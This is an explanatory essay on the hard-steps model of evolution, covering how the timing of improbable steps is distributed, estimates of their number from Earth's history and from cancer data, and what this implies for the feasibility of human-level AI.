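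A commenter on a forum discussion of the lock example ran a simulation and objected that the steps were not evenly spaced. The simulation used six locks and a limit of 1,000 attempts, with chances of success per attempt ranging from one in a thousand to one in a hundred million. The locks had similar distributions in successful runs, but the commenter found a standard deviation of about 300 between the picking times. The commenter concluded that in a typical run one or two locks open quickly while the others take most of the time.

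That conclusion is right about individual runs. With six hard steps, the two longest of the seven gaps take up about 60% of the window on average, and the two shortest about 6%. But the figure of 300 probably describes when the locks opened, not the gaps. The gaps should have a standard deviation of about 130 attempts, while a point placed at random between 0 and 1,000 has a standard deviation of 289. Either way, the simulation contradicts only the misreading, not Hanson's claim about averages.

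The gaps also affect each other because they must fit into the same window. If the first of five hard steps takes half the window, the other four and the leftover time must share the remaining half, so each averages 10% of the window instead of 17%. A slow first step in a successful chain therefore implies faster later steps. In the forward-looking forecast with a shared uncertain rate, by contrast, a slow first insight suggested that the others would be slow too.

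### Steps in any order and along different routes

Suppose the hard steps can happen in any order and the searches for all of them begin at the start of the window. Each step that succeeds is then equally likely to do so at any time in the window, so the sorted dates are n random points in order, as before. With five steps, the average gap between successive completions is a sixth of the window in both cases. The average search also lasts a sixth of the window when the order is fixed, but it lasts half the window when the searches run in parallel.

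Five unrelated events scattered at random over the window would give the same pattern, so even spacing doesn't show that the steps were connected, let alone that each could happen only after the one before it.

Shulman and Bostrom state that allowing some steps to happen in any order lowers the upper limit on the number of hard steps. If every step is hard, though, the limit stays the same. The chance that all n steps are complete by time t, given that they are complete by T, is (t/T)ⁿ with or without a fixed order.

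A step may also have several solutions, and evolution or a researcher needs to find only one. The rates for the different solutions add up. If each of ten solutions would take 1,000 hours to find on average, the step takes 100 hours on average, so it is still hard if the window is one hour. With 100,000 such solutions, the step would take 0.01 hours on average and be easy.

The alternatives can also lead in different directions. In *New Hard Steps Results*, Hanson reports that the statistician David Aldous extended the result to any tree of possible paths. At each fork, several processes compete, and the first to succeed determines the branch. The processes can have any mixture of difficulties. The rates cancel along each route, so routes with the same number of hard steps give the same pattern of dates. If the number differs, most successes usually come from the routes with fewer hard steps,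 because each extra hard step makes success much rarer.

Shulman and Bostrom describe a kind of branching that we can't detect from the dates. In their example, some kind of nervous system evolves quickly on most planets, but only a few designs can eventually lead to human-level intelligence. Whichever design comes first takes over the available ecological niches and prevents the others from emerging. Most planets are then left with an unsuitable design, but on the few that get a suitable one, it appears just as quickly.

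A lock that jams would have the same effect. Suppose a lock takes 1,000 hours to pick on average but jams permanently after an average of 0.01 hours. Only about one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, and the successful attempts take 0.01 hours on average, because the lock usually jams before a slower attempt can succeed. This very improbable step would look easy if judged by its duration. A short duration is therefore evidence of an easy step only if a failed attempt doesn't prevent further attempts.

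### Delays and events with a single chance

A fixed delay D uses up part of the window, so each hard step, and the time left after the last one, averages (T − D)/(n + 1). Suppose someone opens five hard locks within an hour, but has to wait twelve minutes after opening the second before starting on the third. The remaining 48 minutes divide into six gaps that average eight minutes each. An observer who didn't know about the delay would see an average of twenty minutes between the second and third locks and eight minutes for every other gap, and might wrongly conclude that the third lock was unusually hard.

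Delays also reduce the number of hard steps that fit a given leftover time. If eight minutes remain, dividing the whole hour by eight suggests six or seven steps, but subtracting the delay first gives the correct answer, five. Shulman and Bostrom note that the upper limit on the number of hard steps is therefore lower if some steps include a built-in delay.

If every step were a slow process that was nearly certain to finish, the deadline would not even out the steps. Lingam and Loeb discuss this possibility under the name "long fuse". Each step's duration would depend on its own process, as in a building project, so the steps could have very different lengths.

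An event that gets only one chance makes success rarer without affecting the dates of the other steps. In *Hope For A Lumpy Filter*, Hanson suggests the genetic code may be an example. If early life happened to use an unsuitable code, that life might become too well established for life with a better code to replace it. Such events needn't be evenly spaced, and dates provide little evidence about how many there were or how improbable they were.

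### Steps that count as several

Some events become more likely the longer the search for them has lasted. For example, a new search might build up useful parts before it can combine them. *New Hard Steps Results* says that the even spacing holds whenever the chance of success per unit of time is nearly constant near the start of the search. According to the post, Aldous extended this result to chances that start at zero and rise in proportion to the time spent searching. Only the chance of success early in the search matters, because a hard step that succeeds within the window always does so early compared with its expected time.

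The chance of completing a step of this rising kind grows as the square of the time available, so each counts as two ordinary hard steps. The steps still take equal time on average, but the leftover time averages only half as long as one step. With five such steps, each averages 2/11 (18%) of the window, and the leftover time averages 1/11 (9%).

More generally, Hanson and colleagues allow the chance of completing a step within time t to grow as a power of t that differs between steps. The power for the whole chain is the sum of these powers. The average durations are proportional to the powers, with the leftover time counting as one. In a chain with two ordinary hard steps, which have a power of one each, and their four-part species, which has a power of four, the species takes 4/7 of the window on average, while the two other steps and the leftover time take 1/7 each.

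### Changing conditions and lost steps

The rates of all the steps might also change together, for instance because the number of organisms increases. If all the rates double halfway through the window, two thirds of the hard steps fall in the second half on average. The result still holds if one measures time by the number of opportunities instead of by the clock, but the dates are no longer evenly spaced. Carter considered adding changing rates to the model but decided it was hardly worth the trouble, because the random scatter in the dates is about as large as the average spacing. This is reasonable for modest changes, but a thousandfold increase in the rates would put nearly all the steps after the increase.

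Hanson found similar results when the window closes at a random time. Suppose the window has a constant chance of closing at any moment and stays open for one hour on average. Each hard step in a successful chain then takes an hour on average, and the window stays open for another hour on average after the last step. With five hard steps, successful chains come from windows that stayed open for six hours on average. The gaps between steps are still equal on average, but estimating them from the average one-hour window would make them far too short.

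Finally, the model assumes that a completed step stays complete. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the organisms carrying an important innovation could die out, for example after an asteroid impact, and the innovation would then have to evolve again. Successful chains would tend to be those that completed the vulnerable steps in quick succession, before anything could undo them. This could happen well before the end of the window, leaving more time afterward than the basic model expects, so someone using that model would count too few hard steps.

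However, the chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available. Shulman and Bostrom think this greatly weakens the objection at plausible rates of catastrophe. Over a long enough period, the risk of catastrophe would still outweigh this growth, because the chance of avoiding every catastrophe falls exponentially.

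## What the history of life and of cancer says about the model

Life on Earth provides a single successful chain, and nobody knows which of its events were hard steps. Carter and others have estimated the number of hard steps from the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable and from the dates of major events in evolution. Their estimates range from one to about twelve. Cancer allows a better check, because doctors have recorded millions of cases and biologists can look for the mutations in each tumour.

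### Counting steps from the time left

With n hard steps, the last one happens on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the window. Dividing the time that has passed by the time that remains therefore gives an estimate of n. Carter originally placed humans about halfway through the window, which gives one hard step. In 1983 he concluded that there had been at least one and probably no more than two. The newer forecast, that about one billion years remain, gives five. In 2007, Carter put the likely range at four to eight, with six perhaps the best fit.

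Watson (2008), in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, also assumed that about a billion years remain, and concluded that there were fewer than ten hard steps, with four as his best guess. Mills and colleagues cite estimates that the biosphere, or at least its land plants, will last another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. Dividing the Earth's age of 4.6 billion years by these figures gives 2.4 to 4.6 hard steps.

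Hanson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two intervals. They start the window when the Earth first became habitable, which makes it about 5.4 billion years long. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which implies 3.9 hard steps. If the origin of life was also a hard step, the time it took should have the same average as the time left over. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the window opened, so this interval would imply 12.5 steps, or between 5.7 and 26 given the uncertainty about when life began. Hanson and colleagues suggest a middle figure of at least six.

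The gap between 3.9 and 12.5 is normal under the model, because the intervals in a successful chain vary widely. In 53% of randomly chosen pairs, the longer interval is at least 2.75 times the shorter, as it is here. The table shows how often chains with different numbers of hard steps would produce intervals like the Earth's.

| Hard steps | Chance that at least 1.1 billion years remain | Chance that the first step takes 0.4 billion years or less |
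|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 7% |
| 2 | 63% | 14% |
| 4 | 40% | 26% |
| 6 | 25% | 37% |
| 12 | 6% | 60% |
| 20 | 1% | 79% |

Seven hard steps fit the two intervals together best, but any number from three to thirteen fits at least half as well. More accurate dates would not narrow this range much, since most of the uncertainty comes from the randomness of the steps.

The higher estimate also depends on the origin of life being a hard step. If it was easy, the 0.4 billion years are just the time that easy step took, and the number of hard steps has to be estimated from the leftover time alone. Some hard steps may also have happened before life reached the Earth. Hanson and colleagues take this possibility seriously because the earliest known life was already enormously complex, and Carter thought it very plausible that life began on Mars.

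### Matching steps to dated events

Carter also compared the model with the fossil record, using a list of transitions from the palaeobiologist J. William Schopf. The six steps are the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria about 3.5 billion years ago, cells with nuclei (eukaryotes) by 1.8 billion and perhaps as early as 2.5 billion, sexual reproduction about 1.2 billion, large animals about 0.6 billion, and human civilization. Carter put the gaps between steps at 0.6 to 1.3 billion years, with an average of about 0.8 billion, which is close to the time remaining.

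These figures depend on the early date for eukaryotes. With the later date, the gaps are 1.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 billion years. Hard steps could produce either pattern. Carter warned against taking the best fit too seriously, given the scatter and the uncertain length of the window.

Carter's second argument was less careful. Geologists divide the Earth's history into four eons, two of which lasted about twice as long as the others. Carter assigned two hard steps to each long eon and one to each short eon, and again arrived at six. But a chain of hard steps often contains a gap much longer than the rest, so a long eon is no reason to add another step.

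In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler listed ten hard steps, proposing that each must have happened only once, involve many genes, and be essential for intelligent life. They required many genes to exclude traits that had evolved several times and then vanished from all lineages but one, since they thought a complex trait would leave traces in its descendants. Mills and colleagues compared eight publications and found between two and ten steps in each. All eight included the origin of life and the arrival of humans, but only six included eukaryotes and four included animals.

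Watson shortened such a list by looking at when the steps happened. Replicating molecules, chromosomes and the genetic code all appeared within the first few hundred million years, so he argued that at most one of them was likely to have been hard. He also tried identifying the hard steps with upheavals in the planet's chemistry, and suggested two candidates, the boundaries between eons about 2.5 billion and 0.54 billion years ago.

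### Estimating how hard the steps were

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) fixed the list of steps and estimated how hard each one was. The usual procedure is to assume that the steps were hard and estimate how many there were. Their longest chain consists of the origin of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and intelligence.

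They used Bayes's rule, which starts from a range of possibilities and gives more weight to those that make the evidence more likely. For each step, they first gave equal weight to every order of magnitude of expected time between roughly the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide and 10 billion billion years. They then calculated how likely the Earth's dates would be for each combination of expected times, given that all four steps finished within the window. This condition accounts for the observation selection effect.

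Before the dates were included, combinations that gave intelligence more than a 1% chance of evolving in time had 18% of the weight. Afterwards, they had 0.03%, and combinations that gave it less than a one-in-a-trillion chance had nearly 99%.

The dates are strong evidence against easy steps, because an easy step should have followed soon after the one before it. But they can't show how hard the steps were, because in chains that succeed, the timing of hard steps barely depends on their rates. The one-in-a-trillion figure therefore depends heavily on the longest expected times the researchers allowed at the start.

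Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate how far the limit would have to fall to change the result. In a version with three steps, putting even 10% of the weight on intelligence having had more than a 10% chance would require capping each step's expected time at 40 billion years or less. They consider such a limit unreasonable, since some steps may have needed an extremely rare combination of parts. That seems a good reason not to rule out long times, though it doesn't show that any step needed such luck.

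Finding that a step happened twice would be more informative than finding older fossils. Even eukaryote fossils from three billion years ago would not rule out an expected time of more than 1,000 billion years for eukaryotes to evolve, but a second, independent origin would. The chain of hard steps leaves out multicellular life because it seems to have evolved more than 40 times.

Their conclusion also depends on our existence not being evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Some philosophers accept the self-indication assumption, which gives a theory more weight the more observers it implies. Easy steps would produce far more observers, so this assumption reverses the result. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues don't adopt it, partly because it would also favour any bizarre theory that implied a large enough population.

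### Catastrophes that undo steps

Watson had ruled out steps that came too close together. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, show that such steps could still have been hard if catastrophes were able to undo them. They modelled six steps, each with an expected time of 1,000 windows, and let catastrophes undo the first two until the third was complete. At a hundred catastrophes per window, successful chains completed the first three steps almost together and the rest at even intervals, so someone counting steps from the dates would find four instead of six.

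Replicating molecules, chromosomes and the genetic code could therefore all have been hard steps. If complex organisms are more vulnerable than simple ones, later steps should come faster and faster. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest that the burst of complexity in the last 500 million years may therefore include hard steps that earlier counts missed.

This makes the hard-steps model more realistic but also harder to test, because evenly spaced dates fit the basic version and clustered dates fit a version with catastrophes at the right moments. Independent evidence about the catastrophes would help to test it. A hundred catastrophes per window would mean one about every 50 million years, each severe enough to undo a step. For gamma-ray bursts, an often-suggested type of cosmic explosion, the highest estimate cited is one mass extinction per 170 million years, and bursts that sterilise the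 planet would be far rarer.

They also tested whether catastrophes could replace hard steps. In this version, each of five steps takes a tenth of the window on average, so without catastrophes intelligence would evolve in time in about 97% of cases. Frequent catastrophes, which become rarer over time, delay the last three steps, while the first two are not vulnerable and happen early. This matches the Earth poorly, because eukaryotes took well over a billion years to appear even though the oceans would have protected them from most gamma-ray bursts. The fossil record also doesn't show land animals repeatedly evolving and being wiped out before the present ones became established.

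### The case for no hard steps

In a 2025 *Science Advances* paper, first posted as a preprint in 2024, Mills and colleagues challenge the idea that an event was improbable because it happened only once. They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and humans. Each has a single surviving lineage, but other lineages may have made the same transition and died out.

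Chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis, show that an evolutionary step that appears to have happened only once may have happened more often. Biologists long believed that chloroplasts had originated only once, over a billion years ago, when a cell took in a photosynthesising bacterium. They then discovered that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently acquired something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out in the distant past, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised their fossils as evidence of a second origin.

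A successful lineage may also prevent others from following it. The first photosynthesisers to release oxygen could have outcompeted any later lineage that had not yet perfected the chemistry. The oxygen they added to the air also destroyed the conditions in which life had begun, so life could hardly start again even if it had started easily the first time.

Mills and colleagues explain the timing by changes in the environment. The atmosphere contained almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's level, and open fires need about 88%. Human civilization was therefore impossible for roughly the first 91% of the Earth's history, however lucky evolution was. Schwartzman and Lineweaver had likewise argued in *Temperature, Biogenesis*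 that the physics and chemistry of the environment probably forced the major events in evolution.

The explanation works best for humans. Eukaryotes probably needed very little oxygen and had enough from about 2.2 billion years ago, but their oldest accepted fossils are about 1.65 billion years old, and the oldest from the group that includes all living eukaryotes are only about 1.05 billion. Animals may have needed more, but by some estimates the air had enough oxygen for them hundreds of millions of years before they appeared. One proposal is that the early oceans were too hot for photosynthesis, at over 70°C, though many climate models put them below 40°C. Mills and colleagues acknowledge these disputes and suggest that several conditions together may have determined the timing.

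Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a simple version of the oxygen explanation. They assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence had to wait for land vertebrates. Both steps then looked much faster, but over 60% of the weight was still on chances below one in a trillion. This is a weak objection to Mills and colleagues, because the selection effect always allows for quick steps to have been extremely lucky, and the test gives no positive reason to think they were.

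### Hanson's reply

Hanson grants that the timing of each known transition might have depended on the right environment. But he points to the even spacing of the transitions, and he thinks that without hard steps it would be a remarkable coincidence for the typical gap to be about as long as the time remaining.

The even spacing is weaker evidence than he suggests. The five candidates that Mills and colleagues examine span about 3.4 billion years, so they are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest of the four gaps is only two to three times the shortest. Hard steps would usually be less regular, with the longest of four gaps within three times the shortest in only 10% of successful chains and within twice the shortest in 3%. The average gap also depends on how many events are on the list. Ten events over the same period would be less than half as far apart on average,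 which would no longer match the time remaining.

Hanson's argument from the leftover time is stronger, because it doesn't depend on anyone's list. If oxygen held up human evolution, one can still ask why it took about four billion years to build up on a planet that stays habitable for between five and six billion. This is Carter's original puzzle applied to geology instead of biology. Mills and colleagues reply that other planets may develop much faster than the Earth. That is possible, but then most observers would presumably live on the faster planets and have much more time left than we do.

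In 2007, Carter followed Schopf in treating the rise of oxygen as a result of evolution. He suggested that sexual reproduction led to more varied life, which buried more carbon and so left more oxygen in the air. The delay would then be partly a wait for a hard step. Mills and colleagues cite models in which oxygen was bound to rise once photosynthesis had evolved, but they concede that if the rise was improbable, there would be geological hard steps even without biological ones.

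The two accounts can also be combined. Hanson notes that if there was even one hard step, Carter's model still applies to the part of the window that remains after the delays. Carter calculated that if the window for intelligence opened only when oxygen rose, within the last billion years or so, the number of hard steps would drop to one or two. One or two hard steps seem at least as plausible as six or none.

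Hanson also objects that if intelligence evolves readily on planets like ours, something else must account for the Great Filter. Mills and colleagues allow that few planets may start with the right mass or composition. Hanson replies that they treat this as a modest obstacle, so an enormous one must still lie ahead of us. Mills and colleagues don't think the lack of any sign of other civilizations needs much explaining, because astronomers have searched so little of the sky.

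Observations of other planets could help settle the matter. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If the origin of life was hard, signs of any life should be rare. If only photosynthesis was hard, many planets should have simple life, but few should have much oxygen.

### Cancer and the multistage model

Cancer researchers were using the same mathematics thirty years before Carter. In a model from 1953, a cell becomes cancerous after collecting several mutations, each of which takes much longer than a human life on average. Hanson and colleagues note that people have about 30 trillion cells and that about 40% of people develop cancer, so any one cell has about a one in 60 trillion chance of becoming cancerous. If seven mutations were needed, in a fixed order and at equal rates, each would take about 27 lifetimes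 on average.

The chance that a cell has collected all n mutations by age t grows as tⁿ. The rate of new cancer cases at a given age is the slope of that curve, so it grows as t^(n−1). The statistician Peter Armitage and the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported in 1954 that death rates from many cancers rose roughly as the sixth power of age, which implies n = 7. By this rule, a person of 70 is 64 times as likely to die of such a cancer in a given year as a person of 35. According to Hanson and colleagues, later work has confirmed the power law, and human cancers typically require six or seven hard mutations but sometimes only two.

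Tumour sequencing suggests that the typical number is lower. A tumour can contain thousands of mutations, most of them harmless, so researchers have to identify the drivers, the ones that help it grow. In *Universal Patterns of Selection in Cancer and Somatic Tissues* (2017), Martincorena and colleagues used statistical methods on 7,664 tumours of 29 types and estimated an average of about four driver mutations per tumour, counting only single-letter changes in protein-coding genes. The average ranged from less than one in thyroid and testicular cancers to more than ten in cancers of the bowel and womb lining.

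Some driver mutations may speed up a cancer without being necessary for it. In *Only three driver gene mutations are required for the development of lung and colorectal cancers* (2015), Tomasetti and colleagues estimated how many are necessary by comparing groups of patients whose cells mutate at different rates, such as smokers and non-smokers. If the mutation rate triples, a cancer that needs three mutations becomes 27 times as common, and one that needs seven becomes over 2,000 times as common. The differences they found fitted three mutations, less than half the number Armitage and Doll had inferred from how cancer rates rise with age.

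One likely reason is that some mutations make a cell multiply. The next mutation can then happen in any of the cell's descendants, so it becomes more likely as they increase in number. Armitage and Doll themselves showed in 1957 that just two stages, with the affected cells multiplying in between, could also produce the steep rise with age. Other stages may be changes that aren't included in a count of mutated genes. The steepness of the curve is therefore a poor guide to the number of mutations, even though researchers can measure it from very large numbers of cases. Evolution may have worked in a similar way, since a successful innovation can spread to many more organisms, and the next step can then happen in any of them.

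## What evolution's hard steps imply for the difficulty of AI

One argument for the feasibility of AI is that natural selection produced human intelligence without planning, so engineers, who can plan, will manage it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers argued from two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary physical means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

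Shulman and Bostrom examined this argument in 2012. They define human-level AI as systems that match or exceed people in virtually all domains of interest, which is close to general AI. They point out that the argument only works if evolution produces intelligence fairly reliably, and that its having done so once on Earth doesn't establish this.

Two scenarios differ in how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. In the first, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the second, workable designs for intelligence are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever gets one. In either scenario, every civilization that looks into its own past will find that intelligence evolved there.

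Shulman's slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* contrast intelligence with sonar. The presence of sonar on Earth is evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, we would expect to live on a planet without it. The same reasoning fails for intelligence because of the observation selection effect. However hard intelligence is to evolve, we would find ourselves on a planet where it had evolved. The fact that both evolved within about four billion years therefore doesn't show that they are about equally hard to build.

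### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

How to correct for this bias is disputed. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you had been picked at random from all the observers in your reference class, which might be "humans" or "intelligent beings". The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, other things being equal, your existence favours theories on which many observers exist.

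Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know the rules, and the number on your door is 10 or lower.

Under SSA, you start by treating heads and tails as equally likely. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. Learning that you are in one of those rooms therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under SIA, you start by treating tails as a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning your room number cancels this, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

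If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, SSA gives no reason to prefer either scenario, because in both, every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. SIA multiplies the odds of the easy scenario by 10^1000, because that scenario produces that many times more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if the rest of the evidence favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard scenario is false.

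However, SIA doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. Intelligence took billions of years to appear on Earth, and we see no sign of it elsewhere. Fewer observers would see this if intelligence evolved very quickly everywhere. SIA is therefore compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not with anything like one planet in 10^1000.

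Many people distrust SIA because it settles a biological question with almost no biological evidence. It also implies that anyone who gives any chance above zero to there being infinitely many observers like them must become certain of it. In a forum discussion of the paper, *[LINK] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, one commenter blamed this on careless use of infinity rather than on SIA, which seems at least arguable. People who accept SIA can keep the premise that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve with little help from the fossil record, while everyone else has to look at the details of what happened on Earth.

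### What the leftover time rules out

Shulman applies SSA to planets, treating the Earth as a random draw from all the planets that produced a civilization, as in the hard-steps model. Like Carter, he concludes from our late arrival that intelligence was not very easy to evolve.

The same date also limits the number of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom take the window to be about 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion, or one fifth, remain. The hard steps in a successful chain fall at random over the window, so each has a 0.8 chance of falling in the first four fifths. With seven hard steps, the chance that all of them do is 0.8⁷, or 21%, a figure Shulman and Bostrom credit to Hanson.

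The claim heading this part of the paper, that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps, is stronger than the calculation supports. An outcome with a 21% chance is not surprising, and the chance only falls below 5% at fourteen steps. Shorter chains don't fit much better. If they succeed, a chain of seven steps is only about 10% less likely than a chain of four or five to finish at almost exactly our date.

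The leftover time is also uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom describe a billion years as an upper bound, since some natural event might have ended the Earth's habitability sooner. If only half of the 1.1 billion years had been available, 44% of chains with seven hard steps would have finished as early as ours.

The evidence against very long chains is much stronger. With a hundred hard steps, the chance of finishing this early is about one in five billion. Shulman and Bostrom therefore reject the idea that extraordinary luck sped up the evolution of intelligence throughout the last few billion years. A few extremely lucky events may have occurred, but ordinary evolution must account for the progress between them.

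A commenter in the forum discussion asked why this should make anyone more optimistic about AI, since the Earth's dates also count against chains of very many easy steps. One of the paper's authors replied by assuming that intelligence is rare, evolving in fewer than 1% of star systems like ours. If so, something made it hard to evolve, and before looking at the dates one might have guessed ten obstacles, a hundred or a billion. The dates leave only a handful, which engineers should find easier to work around than a larger number.

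The argument gives some reason to think that the difficulty of evolving intelligence was concentrated in a few steps, but it doesn't establish that intelligence evolves easily. Most of the benefit for AI depends on which steps those were.

### The six million years since the chimpanzee

Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor. They don't show the calculation, but the conclusion follows from the random scatter of the dates at which hard steps occur.

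Suppose civilization appeared almost immediately after the last hard step because everything that remained was easy. The last hard step, which might have been language, is then recent by assumption. The other hard steps fall at random over the 4.4 billion years before it, and six million years is 0.14% of that time. If there were five hard steps in all, the chance that any of the other four falls within the last six million years is about 0.5%.

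This reasoning does not exclude one recent hard step. An arbitrary period of six million years is very unlikely to contain a hard step, but this period is not arbitrary, because it ends when the chain is completed.

The bound weakens quickly for longer periods:

| Period beginning with | Length (million years) | Chance of a second hard step, if there were five in all | If there were seven |
|---|---|---|---|
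| Common ancestor with chimpanzees | 6 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| First primates | about 70 | 6% | 9% |
| Common ancestor with crows | about 300 | 25% | 35% |
| Common ancestor with octopuses | at least 560 | 42% | 56% |

Shulman's slides extend the bound to the whole period since the first primates, which is still reasonable. But the dates alone can't rule out two hard steps since animals first evolved simple nervous systems.

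Catastrophes that undo steps could in principle weaken even the chimpanzee bound, because the chains that succeed would then be those that completed the vulnerable steps close together. But for two hard steps to fit into six million years, such catastrophes would have to happen every few million years, and major mass extinctions have been far rarer.

When the hard steps occurred matters because AI designers don't have to repeat all of them. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry that powers living cells, though much of evolution's work may have gone into it. Nobody has to invent multicellular bodies either. If the hard steps were the origin of life, eukaryotes and multicellular life, as many lists suggest, few are left for the period when brains developed. Shulman adds that engineers can study and dissect the nervous systems of living animals, so they don't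 have to rediscover everything in them.

### Octopuses and crows

The dates leave a long gap between the first nervous systems and the first primates, and evidence from other intelligent animals helps to fill it. The selection effect guarantees only that every feature needed for our intelligence evolved at least once among our ancestors, so it gives no reason to expect similar abilities in other lineages. If they did evolve there, evolution probably didn't need extraordinary luck to produce them.

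The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large central nervous systems, heavier for their body size than those of fish or reptiles, and they use tools and remember what they learn. Crows make tools in the wild, and without any training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

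Complex learning, memory and tool use therefore evolved several times from that wormlike ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving these abilities was probably not extremely hard once simple nervous systems existed. This conclusion is better supported than the limit of seven hard steps, because it doesn't depend on counting steps or on knowing how long the Earth will remain habitable.

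It covers only part of the distance to human intelligence, however. Shulman lists three ways to read the evidence:

- Human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve from a simple nervous system.
- A hard step separates the intelligence of chimpanzees, crows and octopuses from ours.
- The common ancestor happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend, and we descend from it because planets without such a design produce no observers.

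The first species to reach human-level intelligence may usually prevent others from following. Humans have driven many species to extinction and taken over the niche of the dominant tool-user. A new civilization could therefore be alone on its planet even if intelligence were easy to evolve, so the absence of other human-level species on Earth may not count against the first reading.

Another explanation is that other animals lacked a use for more intelligence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, attributed to Shulman and the writer Gwern the view that birds also evolved a brain design that would work at a larger scale. A bird with a much bigger brain would be too heavy to fly, so natural selection didn't favor bigger brains. Humans had hands and could use extra intelligence. If this is right, crows faced an obstacle that computers don't face.

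Patel also suggested that the basic algorithm may be simple because, he said, intelligence like a squirrel's appeared right after the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms that he dated to about 600 million years ago. The dates don't support this, since Shulman's slides put the Cambrian explosion at 580 million years ago and the first mammals at 280 million, which leaves about 300 million years in which something difficult could have happened.

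### Where the difficulty could still be hidden

The animals' abilities may be less similar to ours than they look. Shulman and Bostrom compare the animals to chess programs, which beat people at chess using methods that don't carry over easily to other tasks. If an octopus solves problems with a kind of brain that evolution could never have extended to a human level, we could learn little from its intelligence about how hard ours was to produce.

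All these animals also inherited their neurons from the same ancestor, and nervous systems may have evolved only once. Eyes evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy, yet all of them use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which their common ancestor already had. Intelligence could likewise require some obscure feature of early neurons that was extremely unlikely to evolve. This is less worrying for AI if engineers can copy the feature. Computer models of single neurons have predicted their behaviour quite well, but they could still omit a detail that intelligence requires.

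If evolution waited a very long time for that lucky feature, it counts as one of the few hard steps. If evolution had only one chance at it, as in Shulman and Bostrom's example of an unsuitable nervous system that blocks better ones, it leaves no trace in the dates. The limit on hard steps does not apply to this kind of luck, and octopuses and crows can't reveal it because they benefited from the same luck. Shulman and Bostrom allow that engineers could get stuck in similar dead ends, though people are better than evolution at abandoning an approach and starting again.

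The dates also provide almost no evidence about how hard any single step was. The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* uses this leeway to propose that general intelligence needs a "hard module", which a chimpanzee-like ancestor acquired by sheer luck before natural selection rapidly improved the easier parts around it. The proposal has only one recent hard step, so it is consistent with the chimpanzee bound. If finding such a module is computationally intractable, as the post argues, people could build general AI only by copying the module from the human brain.

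The post's case for intractability is weak. It relies on similarities between general intelligence and problems for which every known method becomes impractically slow as the problem grows. Commenters objected that such problems can be manageable at the size people need, and that engineers need only a working program, not the best possible one. The author accepted that human-level AI might still be feasible. Another commenter noted that chimpanzees already show self-awareness and problem-solving, which would put the hard step earlier. Still, the timing of evolution doesn't count against the proposal.

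### Evolution and engineers find different things hard

Even if evolution produced intelligence quite reliably, we still need a reason to think engineers can do the same. Shulman treats the difficulty evolution faced as an upper bound on the difficulty engineers face. Evolution tries small random changes in large populations over many generations, while people can use theory and plan ahead. People have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are all beyond evolution's reach or nearly so. If intelligent search is generally much faster than evolution, whatever evolution produced should be well within our abilities.

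But people have far less time and far fewer trials. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to make up the difference by simulating the evolution of nervous systems. They put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10^25. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 calculations per second, and simulating a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies that by a billion, for a total of 10^37 calculations per second. With cruder or more detailed neuron models, their estimate ranges from 10^31 to 10^44. The fastest supercomputer at the time could do 10^16, and they thought that even another century of progress at the usual pace would not close the gap.

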